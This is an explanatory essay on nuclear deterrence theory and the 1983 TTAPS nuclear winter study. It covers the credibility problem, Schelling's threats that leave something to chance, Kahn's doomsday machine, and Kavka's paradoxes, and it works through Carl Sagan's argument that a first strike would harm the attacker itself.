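# Nuclear winter and the ethics of deterrence: when an attack would destroy the attacker

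## Nuclear deterrence before 1983 and the problem of a believable threat

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through most of the Cold War, and states with nuclear weapons still do. In 1983 a group of scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities could severely darken and cool the Earth, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a large nuclear attack could ruin the country that launched it. This prediction bore on decades-old debates among strategists and philosophers about whether anyone should believe a nuclear threat and what a country would lose by giving up its weapons while its rival kept them.

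The astronomer Carl Sagan counted close to 50,000 nuclear weapons in 1983. About 18,000 of these were strategic warheads, carried on missiles and bombers that could reach the other superpower's territory. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, puts the Cold War peak at about 50,000 warheads, compared with about 13,000 when he wrote.

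### The strategists' vocabulary

Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, wrote in 1946 that the military had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". In the 1980s, an essayist in VQR, an American quarterly, cited Brodie and explained that this purpose had changed because no defence could stop a full-scale nuclear attack, so a government could only try to make one not worth launching.

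A *first strike* is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can fire. In the early 1980s the US Congress argued over costly schemes to protect the Minuteman, a land-based missile, against a Soviet first strike. *Retaliation*, or a second strike, is a nuclear response to a nuclear attack, such as a submarine hidden at sea firing at the country that has just destroyed its own country's missile silos.

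Strategists also sort attacks by their targets. An attack on silos, bomber bases or command posts is *counterforce*, and an attack on cities and industry is *countervalue*. The distinction is less clear in practice, and its critics often pointed out that sixty military targets lay inside Moscow.

Two sides live under *mutual assured destruction* when each could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Submarines did the most to create this situation, because neither navy could find and sink all of the other's. Nye remarks that a government may condemn mutual assured destruction as a policy and still be unable to escape it as a condition.

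*Extended deterrence* is a threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally. The main example was the American commitment to use them, if necessary, against a Soviet army invading West Germany. Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. His *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to prevent other very provocative acts. The distinction matters because a threat made on someone else's behalf is much harder to believe.

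### Why a rational opponent might doubt the threat

Suppose country A deters country B by threatening to destroy B's cities if B attacks. The problem lies in what A would do if B attacked anyway.

1. B attacks anyway, and A's cities burn.
2. A's surviving commanders have to decide whether to fire. The threat existed to prevent the attack, and it can no longer do that. Firing brings back none of A's dead.
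3. Firing would kill millions of people in B who had no part in the decision, and B's remaining weapons might then kill the people in A who are still alive.
4. Commanders who judge only by what they can still achieve therefore hold their fire.
5. B's leaders can work through these steps before they attack. If they take A's commanders to be rational, they have no reason to fear retaliation, and the threat does not deter them.

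The credibility problem is that a state does better if its opponent believes its threat, so it has a good reason to intend something that it will have no good reason to do. The philosopher Frederick Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (2022), traces the problem to the strategic thinking of the 1950s, whose proponents conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and hence irrational. The problem also applies to threats that don't involve nuclear weapons. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), written at RAND, Daniel Ellsberg observed that any threat is somewhat implausible if carrying it out would harm the threatener, and listed four ways around this. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably, stake something that he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be irrational or appear to be.

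There is a fairly good reply to the five steps, at least for a direct attack. B's leaders would need to be nearly sure that A would hold its fire. If B would gain *g* from an attack and lose *L* in retaliation, and the probability of retaliation is *p*, the attack is worthwhile only when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter. Revenge, confusion, or a wish to stop the aggressor from ruling the postwar world might easily make retaliation that likely.

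The reply is weaker for extended deterrence. If Soviet troops crossed into West Germany, American cities would still be intact, and a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union would invite their destruction. An American president would have a strong reason not to keep the promise to defend West Germany with nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders would know it.

One school of strategists, whom the essayist in VQR calls the maximalists, proposed to make the threats believable by making them smaller. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan, wanted forces that could deny the Soviets their objectives "at whatever level of nuclear conflict they contemplate". A president who can answer a limited strike on military targets with another limited strike does not have to choose between surrender and the destruction of the country. The minimalists, among them the political scientist Robert Jervis,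 thought forces that would survive a first strike were enough, because no one could predict where a nuclear war would stop. They also feared that a government that considers its nuclear weapons usable is more likely to use them.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a threat could be believable even if nobody would ever choose to carry it out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes threats in which the final decision "is not altogether under the threatener's control". The threatener creates a risk of war rather than promising to start one. War may then start by itself, through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic, or a wrong guess about the other side's next move.

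Such a threat can arise without anybody planning it. Each time the Soviet Union put pressure on another country, tension rose, both sides put their forces on alert, and an accident became somewhat more likely. Soviet leaders could see that this risk depended on their own conduct. Even if they were certain that no American president would deliberately choose all-out war over a minor provocation, they might still hesitate for fear of an accidental one. If they went ahead and nothing happened, that was little evidence that the next provocation would be safe.

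Schelling saw the American forces in Europe in the same way, as a series of trip wires. Each had a chance of setting off general war, and the chance grew as an invader moved from one to the next. He compared this to two people in a boat. "Row, or I'll tip us both over" is hard to believe, but if the speaker starts rocking the boat, the other person may well row.

Schelling's purest version of such a threat is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a known probability of provoking total war. The box's owner tells the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. The probability has to be small, since the owner runs the risk too and the box may go off before the other side can comply. Schelling mentions a risk of 1 per cent a week. At that rate the chance of war is about 10 per cent after ten weeks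 and about 41 per cent after a year, so the method suits only demands that the opponent can meet quickly.

This answers the credibility problem, but Schelling acknowledges that the threat works only if the danger is real. Nye calls the dilemma the usability paradox: nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, but the greater that prospect, the greater the danger of war. Sharon Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, argues that the peace between the superpowers owed a good deal to luck. Two hydrogen bombs that fell by accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, probably should have exploded. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have passed it on and started a war.

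### Kahn's doomsday machine

A government could also take the decision away from people altogether. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* reprinted in Air Force Magazine, describes a hypothetical device costing perhaps 10 billion dollars whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, linked to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode in the country, the computer sets off the device.

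Kahn meant the machine as a caricature and rejected it, although it looks ideal for preventing a direct attack. No surviving commander has to decide anything, so steps 2 to 4 above drop out, and an enemy who orders an attack knows it will kill him and his own population. But deterrence might still fail, through a coding error for example, and the device then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting the trigger in human hands would not help much, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than build such a machine.

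He was equally doubtful about using the machine to deter lesser offences. If the United States published a list of acts that would make the computer destroy the world, the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own list. Each list would presumably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

Kahn also described a milder device than the doomsday machine, the Homicide Pact Machine, with which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. He noticed that officials found this far less strange, since they preferred being killed by the enemy to being killed by their own equipment. Nuclear winter would make it harder for them to avoid being killed by their own weapons.

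Ellsberg recounts, in a text published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, that Stanley Kubrick took the doomsday machine in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) from Kahn. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed the machine but has not yet told anybody when a rogue American commander sends off a bomber. A doomsday machine can deter only people who know about it, so this one does not prevent the attack.

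### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The five steps concern what is rational, but deterrence also raises a moral question. If it would be wrong to destroy an enemy's cities, can it be right to threaten to? Many Christian moralists said no. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka thought the matter was less simple.

He imagines a superpower, N, whose leaders are confident that a threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack, provided that they really intend to carry it out. A bluff would probably leak. They also know that if the attack came, retaliating would be wrong. It would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to the atmosphere to destroy the human race. Kavka calls such a case a Special Deterrent Situation and gives it four conditions:

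- the intention to harm innocent people is probably necessary to prevent a terrible and unjust offence;
- the intention would very likely prevent it;
- the harm threatened is roughly as great as the harm prevented, or smaller;
- there would be conclusive moral reasons against carrying out the threat.

Most people accept what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who means to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour happens to keep quiet. Kavka argues that this conflicts with another plausible principle, that one ought to perform the most useful act when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people will otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. For the leaders of a nation trying to deter an attack,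 the most useful act is to form the intention to retaliate, so it can be right for them to intend what it would be wrong to do.

He explains that an intention usually matters only through the act that follows from it. But a deterrent intention itself affects the opponent, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never comes.

Two more paradoxes follow. Rational and morally good leaders could not form the intention to retaliate, because they see conclusive reasons against doing so. It might then be right for them to corrupt themselves deliberately, through re-education that makes them willing to take revenge. Leaders who are already willing, as Kavka suggests those of the superpowers may be, might do wrong by reforming. Anyone who wanted to disarm on moral grounds had to answer this last claim.

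Kavka admits that real cases may be few, since bluffing is generally a promising option. If retaliation would end the human race, N's case fails the third condition of his definition, because the harm threatened is far greater than the harm prevented. He treats extinction by fallout only as a possibility, and his argument holds as long as that possibility is remote.

The Catholic bishops of the United States kept the principle that Kavka questioned. In May 1983 they adopted the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), by 238 votes to 9 according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*. They wrote that one may not intend moral evil even to save one's own life. They condemned any nuclear attack on population centres, including in retaliation, and saw no situation that could justify starting a nuclear war. Yet they gave deterrence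 "a strictly conditional moral acceptance". Ten years later they restated three conditions, in a text included in the USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security*: a state may deter only the use of nuclear weapons by others, it must seek sufficiency and not superiority, and it must treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

J. Bryan Hehir, the bishops' staff consultant, spoke of a "centimeter of ambiguity" about whether a country could threaten a second strike on a strictly limited target under these terms. That was a weak basis for deterrence, because an adversary who took the bishops' teaching for American policy would have had good reason to doubt that the United States would retaliate with much force. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny drew a simpler conclusion from the same principle. He argued that because it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, a country must give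 up a deterrent that rests on a readiness to commit mass murder.

### What disarming alone was thought to cost

Unilateral disarmament means giving up all or most of one's nuclear weapons without waiting for rivals to do the same. Before 1983 its opponents mainly feared nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail leading to world domination, and Kavka attributes both fears to N's leaders.

Blackmail was the easier of the two for the enemy. A state with nuclear weapons can credibly threaten one without them because it can carry out the threat without suffering nuclear retaliation. It may never have to fire. Paul Nitze, an American official and strategist, wrote in 1956 that the victor in a nuclear war would issue orders and the loser would have to obey them or face "complete chaos or extinction". A disarmed country might have to obey such orders even without a war.

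Supporters of disarmament sometimes accepted the risk of communist rule, saying it was better to be red than dead. Nye answers that unilateral steps could embolden an aggressor and leave a country in effect both red and dead. A superpower that gave up its nuclear weapons would also withdraw its protection from its allies, some of which might then build weapons of their own.

Schelling made the related argument that if everyone disarmed, the first state to rebuild a bomb in the next crisis could use it with impunity. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (not the astronomer Carl Sagan) disputes this because a country with strong conventional forces could still retaliate. He nevertheless opposes unilateral American disarmament.

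People who feared attack or blackmail assumed, almost always without saying so, that a country could use nuclear weapons against a disarmed rival without suffering serious harm, because only the rival's weapons could have inflicted it.

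## The 1983 study that predicted a nuclear winter

The scientists who upset this assumption began by studying dust. In late 1971 the American spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a dust storm that covered the whole planet. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which made the air warmer and the surface colder than usual until the dust settled some months later. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday newspaper supplement Parade, Sagan (1983) recalls that his group could use the amount of dust to calculate how cold the surface should have been. He and two NASA scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, then applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth. They usually calculated a global cooling of a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements.

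Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years, then joined them. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate research, Turco and others had built a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere while studying the extinction of the dinosaurs. The group knew that a ground-level nuclear explosion would lift more than 100,000 tons of fine dust for every megaton of yield, but they had not yet accounted for smoke. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

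In 1982, Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, published "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" in the journal Ambio. They pointed out that thousands of explosions would set fire to cities, forests, farmland, and oil and gas fields. In a passage that AZ Quotes reproduces, they estimated that the noon sunlight reaching the ground would fall by at least a factor of two, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred.

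A report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, credits Crutzen and Birks, and a few investigators after them, with the idea that dimmer sunlight might severely cool places far from any target. Turco's group added smoke to its calculations and found that large regions might freeze even in summer. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* reported that Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter" for this. The paper by Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan appeared in the journal Science on 23 December 1983, and scientists call it TTAPS after the authors' initials.

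### From burning cities to failed harvests

Turco, Toon and colleagues estimate in their 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*, that one 400-kiloton warhead exploding in the air above a city could burn 300 to 500 square kilometres. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 12 kilotons.) The fires would burn wood, fuel, plastics and asphalt roofing. Black soot from open flames matters most for the climate, because it absorbs light far better than the pale, oily smoke of a smouldering fire. Oil and plastics produce much more soot per tonne than wood does.

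Heat from the fires carries the soot upwards. Some of it rises only a few kilometres, where rain can wash it out. In a firestorm, where many fires merge into one, the rising smoke may carry soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, where particles can stay for about a year.

Clear air lets most sunlight through to the ground, which then warms the air above it. Soot absorbs the sunlight instead, so the smoky air heats up while the land below darkens and cools sharply over several days. The oceans store so much heat that they cool by a few degrees at most, which also limits cooling along the coasts. Warm air on top of cold air mixes with it very little, so the smoke stays up longer. The heating also spreads the smoke sideways, and Sagan expected fine particles to cross the equator within weeks.

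Farming can't survive much cooling. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan points to the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora. It cooled the Earth by only about 1 °C on average, yet hard freezes the next year gave Europe and America a "year without a summer". A drop of 12 to 15 °C would end wheat and corn growing in the United States even if all its farm machinery and public services still worked. American cities hold about a week's supply of food. The country's grain stores might feed its people for more than a year, but hardly anyone could move the grain through the cold, the dark and the fallout. Countries that weren't bombed would go hungry too, since many of them import food. Japan, for example, imported three-quarters of its food.

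In a companion paper in Science, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, estimated how nuclear war would affect living things. If a war darkened the sky enough, the plankton at the base of the ocean food chain would die for lack of light. Even modest cooling would badly harm tropical species, because they live with almost no change of season. Ehrlich thought that at best small bands of hunters and gatherers would remain in the Southern Hemisphere. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the conclusion that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

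The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before a treaty stopped them in 1963, and nobody had detected any such cooling. Sagan explains that the tests were spread over many years, so their dust never built up, and that they took place over scrub desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. We can therefore learn almost nothing about smoke from the tests, and nobody can run the experiment that would show its effects.

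### The model and its wars

Turco's team used three linked models. The first described a hypothetical war, with the number, size and targets of the warheads chosen by the team. The second tracked particles of dust and smoke through the air. The third tracked sunlight and heat moving vertically through the atmosphere and calculated the light and temperature at the surface. The team left out the immediate effects of blast, fire and radiation.

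The model was one-dimensional, meaning that it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air in which conditions vary only with height. The team ran it separately for land and for ocean, with sunlight averaged over the year. They tried several dozen wars. In "nominal" cases they set uncertain quantities, such as the size of dust particles, at their most probable values, and in "severe" cases they chose worse values that they still thought plausible. Sagan picked out five cases for his readers:

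| Case | Targets | Yield (megatons) | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | Military sites and cities | 5,000 | 10,400 |
| 11 (nominal) | Military sites only | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| 14 (nominal) | Cities only | 100 | 1,000 |
| 16 (severe) | Military sites only | 5,000 | 700 |
| 17 (severe) | Military sites and cities | 10,000 | 16,160 |

In the two cases with military targets only, the team assumed that nothing burned, so dust caused all the cooling. Even then, average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell temporarily by something like 10 °C, about as much as in an ice age. This suggests that a large counterforce attack on missile silos might damage the climate even if it hit no cities. But the amount of dust was very uncertain, and the severe cases assumed six times as much per megaton as Case 11.

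The baseline war used less than half of the superpowers' combined yield, and only a fifth of that fell on urban or industrial targets. Sagan's notes give the figures needed for a rough estimate of the smoke. The team assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, with 100 kilograms of material consumed per square metre and 1.1 per cent of it rising as smoke, for a total of about 13 million tonnes. For suburbs, they assumed that 230,000 square kilometres burned, with 15 kilograms consumed per square metre and 3.6 per cent rising as smoke, for a total of about 124 million tonnes. Suburbs produced about 90 per cent of the urban smoke in the baseline case.

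Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal, too little for most plants to grow. Sagan told Parade's readers that land temperatures, except along narrow strips of coast, dropped to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. *Nuclear winter*, the Science paper, gives −15 to −25 °C in its abstract for many wars of several thousand megatons. The team's 1990 review describes the 1983 results as an average cooling of 10 to 25 °C over land and 30 to 35 °C in the interior of continents. Sagan's −25 °C is thus closer to the temperature deep inside a continent than to the average over all land.

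### A hundred cities and the threshold

In Case 14 of *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) modelled 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each exploding over the centres of 100 cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. The total yield was one-fiftieth of the baseline and less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic arsenals. Yet they found that light would fall to a few per cent of normal, as in the baseline case, and that land temperatures would stay below freezing for months. Sagan called this "perhaps the greatest surprise in our work".

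Known effects such as blast and ozone loss grow with the number and size of the explosions, so by those measures Case 14 should have been far milder than the baseline war. But the amount of smoke depends on how much there is to burn. In the baseline war, four-fifths of the yield was used on targets outside cities and industrial areas, while in Case 14 every warhead hit an area dense with fuel.

Sagan put the climatic threshold for smoke at about 100 million tonnes, released at roughly the same time. Adding smoke makes little difference until the total reaches that amount, after which the effects quickly become severe. One hundred million tonnes is only about 0.4 grams per square metre when spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

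Such a small amount of smoke can matter because of how heat moves through the air. A thin haze takes some sunlight from the ground, but it warms air that still mixes with the air below, so much of the heat gets back down. When the haze is dense enough to stop most of the light, the hot layer sits over the cold air like a lid. Physicists describe the density of such a layer by its optical depth, τ. A vertical beam of sunlight keeps a fraction e^(−τ) of its strength, about 82 per cent when τ is 0.2 and about 14 per cent when τ is 2. For the attack on 100 cities, Turco's team calculated that the average optical depth across the hemisphere would stay above 2 for weeks.

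Sagan translated the threshold into a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions on the ground at targets such as missile silos. He called the threshold "very rough", and his own figures show why. For Case 14 the team assumed that 3.3 per cent of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the share for inner cities in the baseline case. Even at that rate, producing 100 million tonnes of smoke would require burning about 3 billion tonnes of material, or some 30,000 square kilometres of city centre at 100 kilograms per square metre. That is 300 square kilometres for each of the 100 cities, whereas the whole baseline war burned only 12,000 in total. The study's most startling result therefore depended heavily on how much dense city there was to burn and how much smoke it would give off. Sagan nevertheless drew conclusions from the threshold about first strikes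 and the size of arsenals.

### Limits the authors admitted

The study modelled a single column of air, with no winds to carry smoke away or bring warmth in from the sea. Sagan acknowledged this in Foreign Affairs and asked for a three-dimensional calculation. Preliminary estimates suggested that circulation would reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 per cent, so that a drop of 40 °C would become one of about 30 °C. He thought this would still be catastrophic, and he left the correction out of the rest of his article "to provide a small margin of safety". Such a margin makes sense when planning for disaster, but it meant that he based his policy argument on temperatures he expected to be too low.

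He also listed errors in the other direction. The team had assumed that rain would remove particles at every height in the lower atmosphere, although the upper part may be very dry. They had also ignored the lid of warm air, which might make the cold and dark last more than a year. A war might last for weeks and set more fires than they had assumed.

Sagan reported that half a dozen other calculations had confirmed the results. Government scientists were reaching similar results. In 1983 an internal study at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool continents by up to 30 °C, according to Portside (2024), which reposted an account of the document. Michael MacCracken, an atmospheric scientist at Livermore, projected cooling of perhaps a few tens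 of degrees in the middle of continents and much less near coasts. These results support the mechanism and the rough size of the effect in a very large war, but they don't show whether 100 megatons would be enough.

### The announcement in October 1983

Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, and Science accepted the paper. Sagan decided not to wait for it to appear and published an article in Parade on 30 October. It reached more than 20 million readers, according to All Our Yesterdays' *October 30, 1983* (2023). A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, and its organisers wanted as much public and political attention as possible. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that some 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, and that four Soviet scientists, speaking by satellite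 from Moscow, said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Science published the papers almost eight weeks later.

So other scientists heard the conclusion well before they could read the published method. Parade's readers also got a simpler account than the one in Foreign Affairs. Sagan told them the team had worked out how the particles spread in longitude and latitude, although its model could not do this. He said winds would thin the smoke over the Northern Hemisphere but gave no figure.

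The study entered the debate over nuclear arms as soon as it appeared. Sagan was already calling for the superpowers to cut their arsenals to fewer than 1,000 warheads, and Randall Kehler, who coordinated the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze, said nobody could dismiss the study as the rhetoric of anti-nuclear activists. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called the projections "premature", and his associates at Livermore thought they might be two or three times too severe.

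Some of the criticism had little to do with physics. In a note to a commentary on the conference, *The Long Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, the journal's editors called the gathering a "media event". Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described the publicity effort in detail and stressed that the first scientific journal article came only afterwards. The timing was no evidence against the calculation, which scientists had reviewed in the spring, but it gave people who disliked Sagan's politics an easy reason to distrust his numbers.

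Newspapers, meanwhile, had recognized that a nuclear winter would also endanger the country that fired first. *The unthinkable* (1983), published in The Christian Science Monitor on 4 November, said that billions were going into weapons that, if the scientists were right, were "as dangerous to the senders as to the victims".

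## Carl Sagan's argument that a first strike would be suicide

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in the winter of 1983/84, Carl Sagan argued that a surprise nuclear attack made no sense if it was as dangerous to the attacker as to the victim. He knew that some policymakers would see little practical difference between several hundred million deaths and a higher number. But he thought even they might have to change particular points of nuclear strategy, and he discussed the first strike first.

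Both superpowers had built missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos if its owner fired first. Sagan pointed out that this ability alone gives each side a reason to attack before the other does, even when both have bombers and submarines that would survive.

### From missile silos to self-destruction

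His argument runs as follows.

1. An attacker that wants to disarm its rival has to destroy about 1,050 American or 1,400 Soviet missile silos, along with several dozen bomber bases and airstrips, command centres, submarine ports and other important sites on land.
2. To be fairly sure of destroying a target, the attacker has to aim two or three warheads at it. The whole attack therefore takes at least 2,200 warheads and perhaps as many as 4,500. (Two warheads for each of 1,100 American targets gives the lower figure, and three for each of 1,500 Soviet targets gives the higher one.)
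3. The climatic threshold lies very roughly between 500 and 2,000 warheads, if their yields resemble those of the weapons deployed in 1983.
4. The attack is therefore close to the threshold or well above it.
5. After perhaps ten days, the winds bring the cold and the dark to the attacker's own country.

Sagan concluded that a first strike would be national suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". He used the same image in a lecture at Harvard's Kennedy School, where he spoke of "retribution swift and final" falling on the aggressor, according to Alan Weiner's column *Really Cold War* in Harvard's student newspaper.

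The attacker would also run the older risk of retaliation. Sagan estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of the victim's silos might survive, together with most of its airborne bombers and its submarines at sea. If the victim fired a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal at cities, those 500 warheads could probably cause a nuclear winter by themselves. The smoke from the attacker's own strike would reach it even if the missiles it had held back frightened the victim into surrender.

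### The attacker's calculation

Sagan made this argument in words, but a short formula shows what he added to the older theory of deterrence. An attacker can expect a result of

G − rR − qS

where *G* is what it gains by disarming its rival, *r* is the probability that the rival retaliates, and *R* is what that retaliation costs the attacker. The new terms are *q*, the probability that the attacker's own explosions cause a nuclear winter, and *S*, the harm that this winter does to the attacker. Climatic damage from the victim's weapons belongs in *R*. Before 1983 strategists reasoned as if *q* were zero.

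Suppose that *G* is 10, *R* is 100 and *S* is 50. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose also that the attacker is confident that the victim will not dare to reply, and puts *r* at 5 per cent. The expected cost of retaliation is then 5, and the outcome depends on *q*:

| Probability of nuclear winter (*q*) | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 5 − 0 | +5 |
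| 5% | 10 − 5 − 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10% | 10 − 5 − 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 − 5 − 25 | −20 |
| 100% | 10 − 5 − 50 | −45 |

The attacker breaks even when *q* equals (*G* − *rR*) / *S*, which is 10 per cent here. If the victim is certain not to retaliate, *r* is zero and the break-even point rises to 20 per cent. Even then, the attacker expects to lose by attacking if it puts the chance of a nuclear winter above that.

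Sagan's conclusion holds only if nuclear winter is both fairly likely and very severe. If the winter caused one bad harvest in the attacker's country rather than the collapse of its economy, *S* might be 4 instead of 50, and the attacker would gain more than it lost even if that winter were certain.

The formula also compares an attack with continued peace, which counts as zero. In a crisis, a government may believe that war is coming anyway. If it sees a probability *w* that its rival will strike first, and being struck counts as −100, then waiting is worth −100*w*. With *q* at 50 per cent, attacking is worth −20, so a government that puts *w* above 20 per cent would still rather attack. Nuclear winter gives the rival a reason to hold back too, which should lower *w*, but only if each government knows that the other has understood the danger. Sagan hoped for this kind of effect. He thought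 that fear of a first strike had done much to drive the arms race, and that knowing a first strike was less likely might help reduce the mistrust between the superpowers.

Alan Weiner went further, inferring that a country no longer needed an arsenal large enough to survive an attack and retaliate, because the attack alone would punish the attacker. That follows only if *q* is high and everybody knows it. Sagan wanted both countries to keep a retaliatory force that no attack could destroy.

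### Would an attack on silos make enough smoke?

A first strike of 2,200 to 4,500 warheads would exceed Sagan's general threshold of 500 to 2,000 for nuclear winter, but the threshold depends on what the warheads hit. He acknowledged that his range was probably somewhat too high for explosions in the air over cities and somewhat too low for high-yield explosions on the ground. For surface explosions at silos, he gave a threshold of 2,000 to 3,000, which a strike of 2,200 warheads only just reaches. He therefore claimed only that a large disarming attack would come close to the threshold and might go well beyond it.

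Case 11 of the 1983 study, with 2,250 explosions at military targets and no fires, is close to the smallest first strike. Its 3,000 megatons raised at most 75 million tons of fine dust, below Sagan's dust threshold of about 100 million. Under the severe assumptions of Case 16, 5,000 megatons raised 750 million tons. Whether dust alone would push an attack past the threshold therefore depended mainly on how much fine dust each megaton raised, which the scientists knew only to within a factor of several.

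The cooling in Case 11 shows that even an attack somewhat below the threshold would do serious harm. Sagan thought a real attack of that size would also set many fires and probably wipe out American grain production. North America was then the main reliable source of grain for export.

Sagan's critics questioned his assumptions about fires. The 1985 article in Reason argued that smoke from burning cities caused most of the early cooling in the 1983 study, and that dust from strikes on military sites had a much smaller effect. It cited Craig Chandler, a specialist in forest fires, who believed that the study overestimated smoke from wildfires by a factor of two or more. Northern forests hardly burn for much of the year, and a forest exposed to the flash of an explosion gives off steam that partly shields it. An attacker could therefore start fewer fires and do less immediate damage to its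 own food supply by striking in a snowy month, after its harvest was stored, though Sagan expected the effects in many cases to last for two or more growing seasons.

The effects of a first strike also depended on where the targets were. Many American silos stood among farmland and brush, whereas many important targets in Europe and Asia lay close to forests or cities. The Soviet Union had more silos to hit as well. On Sagan's figures, an American first strike would therefore have used more warheads and started larger fires than a Soviet one. This made his argument a weaker deterrent to a Soviet attack on the Minuteman silos, the attack that worried Congress. Even so, a Soviet planner who read the 1983 study would have found it hard to justify a *q* below 10 per cent, because under some plausible assumptions dust alone would cause a catastrophe.

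Popular accounts did not distinguish between attacks on silos and attacks on cities. In "The Dark Nuclear Winter", the consumer advocate Ralph Nader recalled asking Sagan at the Washington conference in 1983 what was the smallest attack that could start a nuclear winter. Sagan answered that 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons might be enough. Nader concluded that even a "successful" first strike would be suicide. But Sagan's figure comes from Case 14, in which every warhead explodes over a city centre, so it doesn't show what would happen after an attack on missile silos.

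### An attacker who doesn't know

Sagan thought that the superpowers had accidentally built something like Kahn's doomsday machine, with triggers spread across the Northern Hemisphere. The smoke would harm an attacker without anyone deciding to retaliate, so the usual reason for doubting a threat of retaliation, that the victim might choose not to carry it out, did not apply.

Sagan acknowledged, however, that such a machine is useless against an adversary who doesn't know about it, and no American or Soviet leader since 1945 had known of the danger to the climate. For deterrence, *q* is the probability that the attacker's leaders assign to a nuclear winter, not the true probability. Leaders will hold back if they expect a nuclear winter, even mistakenly, but may ruin both countries if they wrongly dismiss the idea.

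Sagan thought Soviet officials would surely learn of the conclusions about nuclear winter, because distinguished Soviet scientists had taken part in the research and he saw no significant disagreement about the results. He considered a major first strike now "much less rational, and therefore, perhaps, much less probable". Alan Weiner agreed with those who said that the Soviets would have to accept the finding before the United States could change its strategy. He thought they would accept it once scientists had confirmed it, because the arms race had shown that scientific knowledge crosses borders.

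Soviet leaders didn't have to be certain of the theory to be deterred by it. With the numbers in the table, a general who thought it had one chance in four of being right would calculate an expected value of −7.5 for an attack. The greater danger was that officials would accept the possibility and carry on as before. The American Defense Department did roughly this in March 1985. It acknowledged that nuclear war could cause a climatic disaster but dismissed the need to re-examine its strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*.

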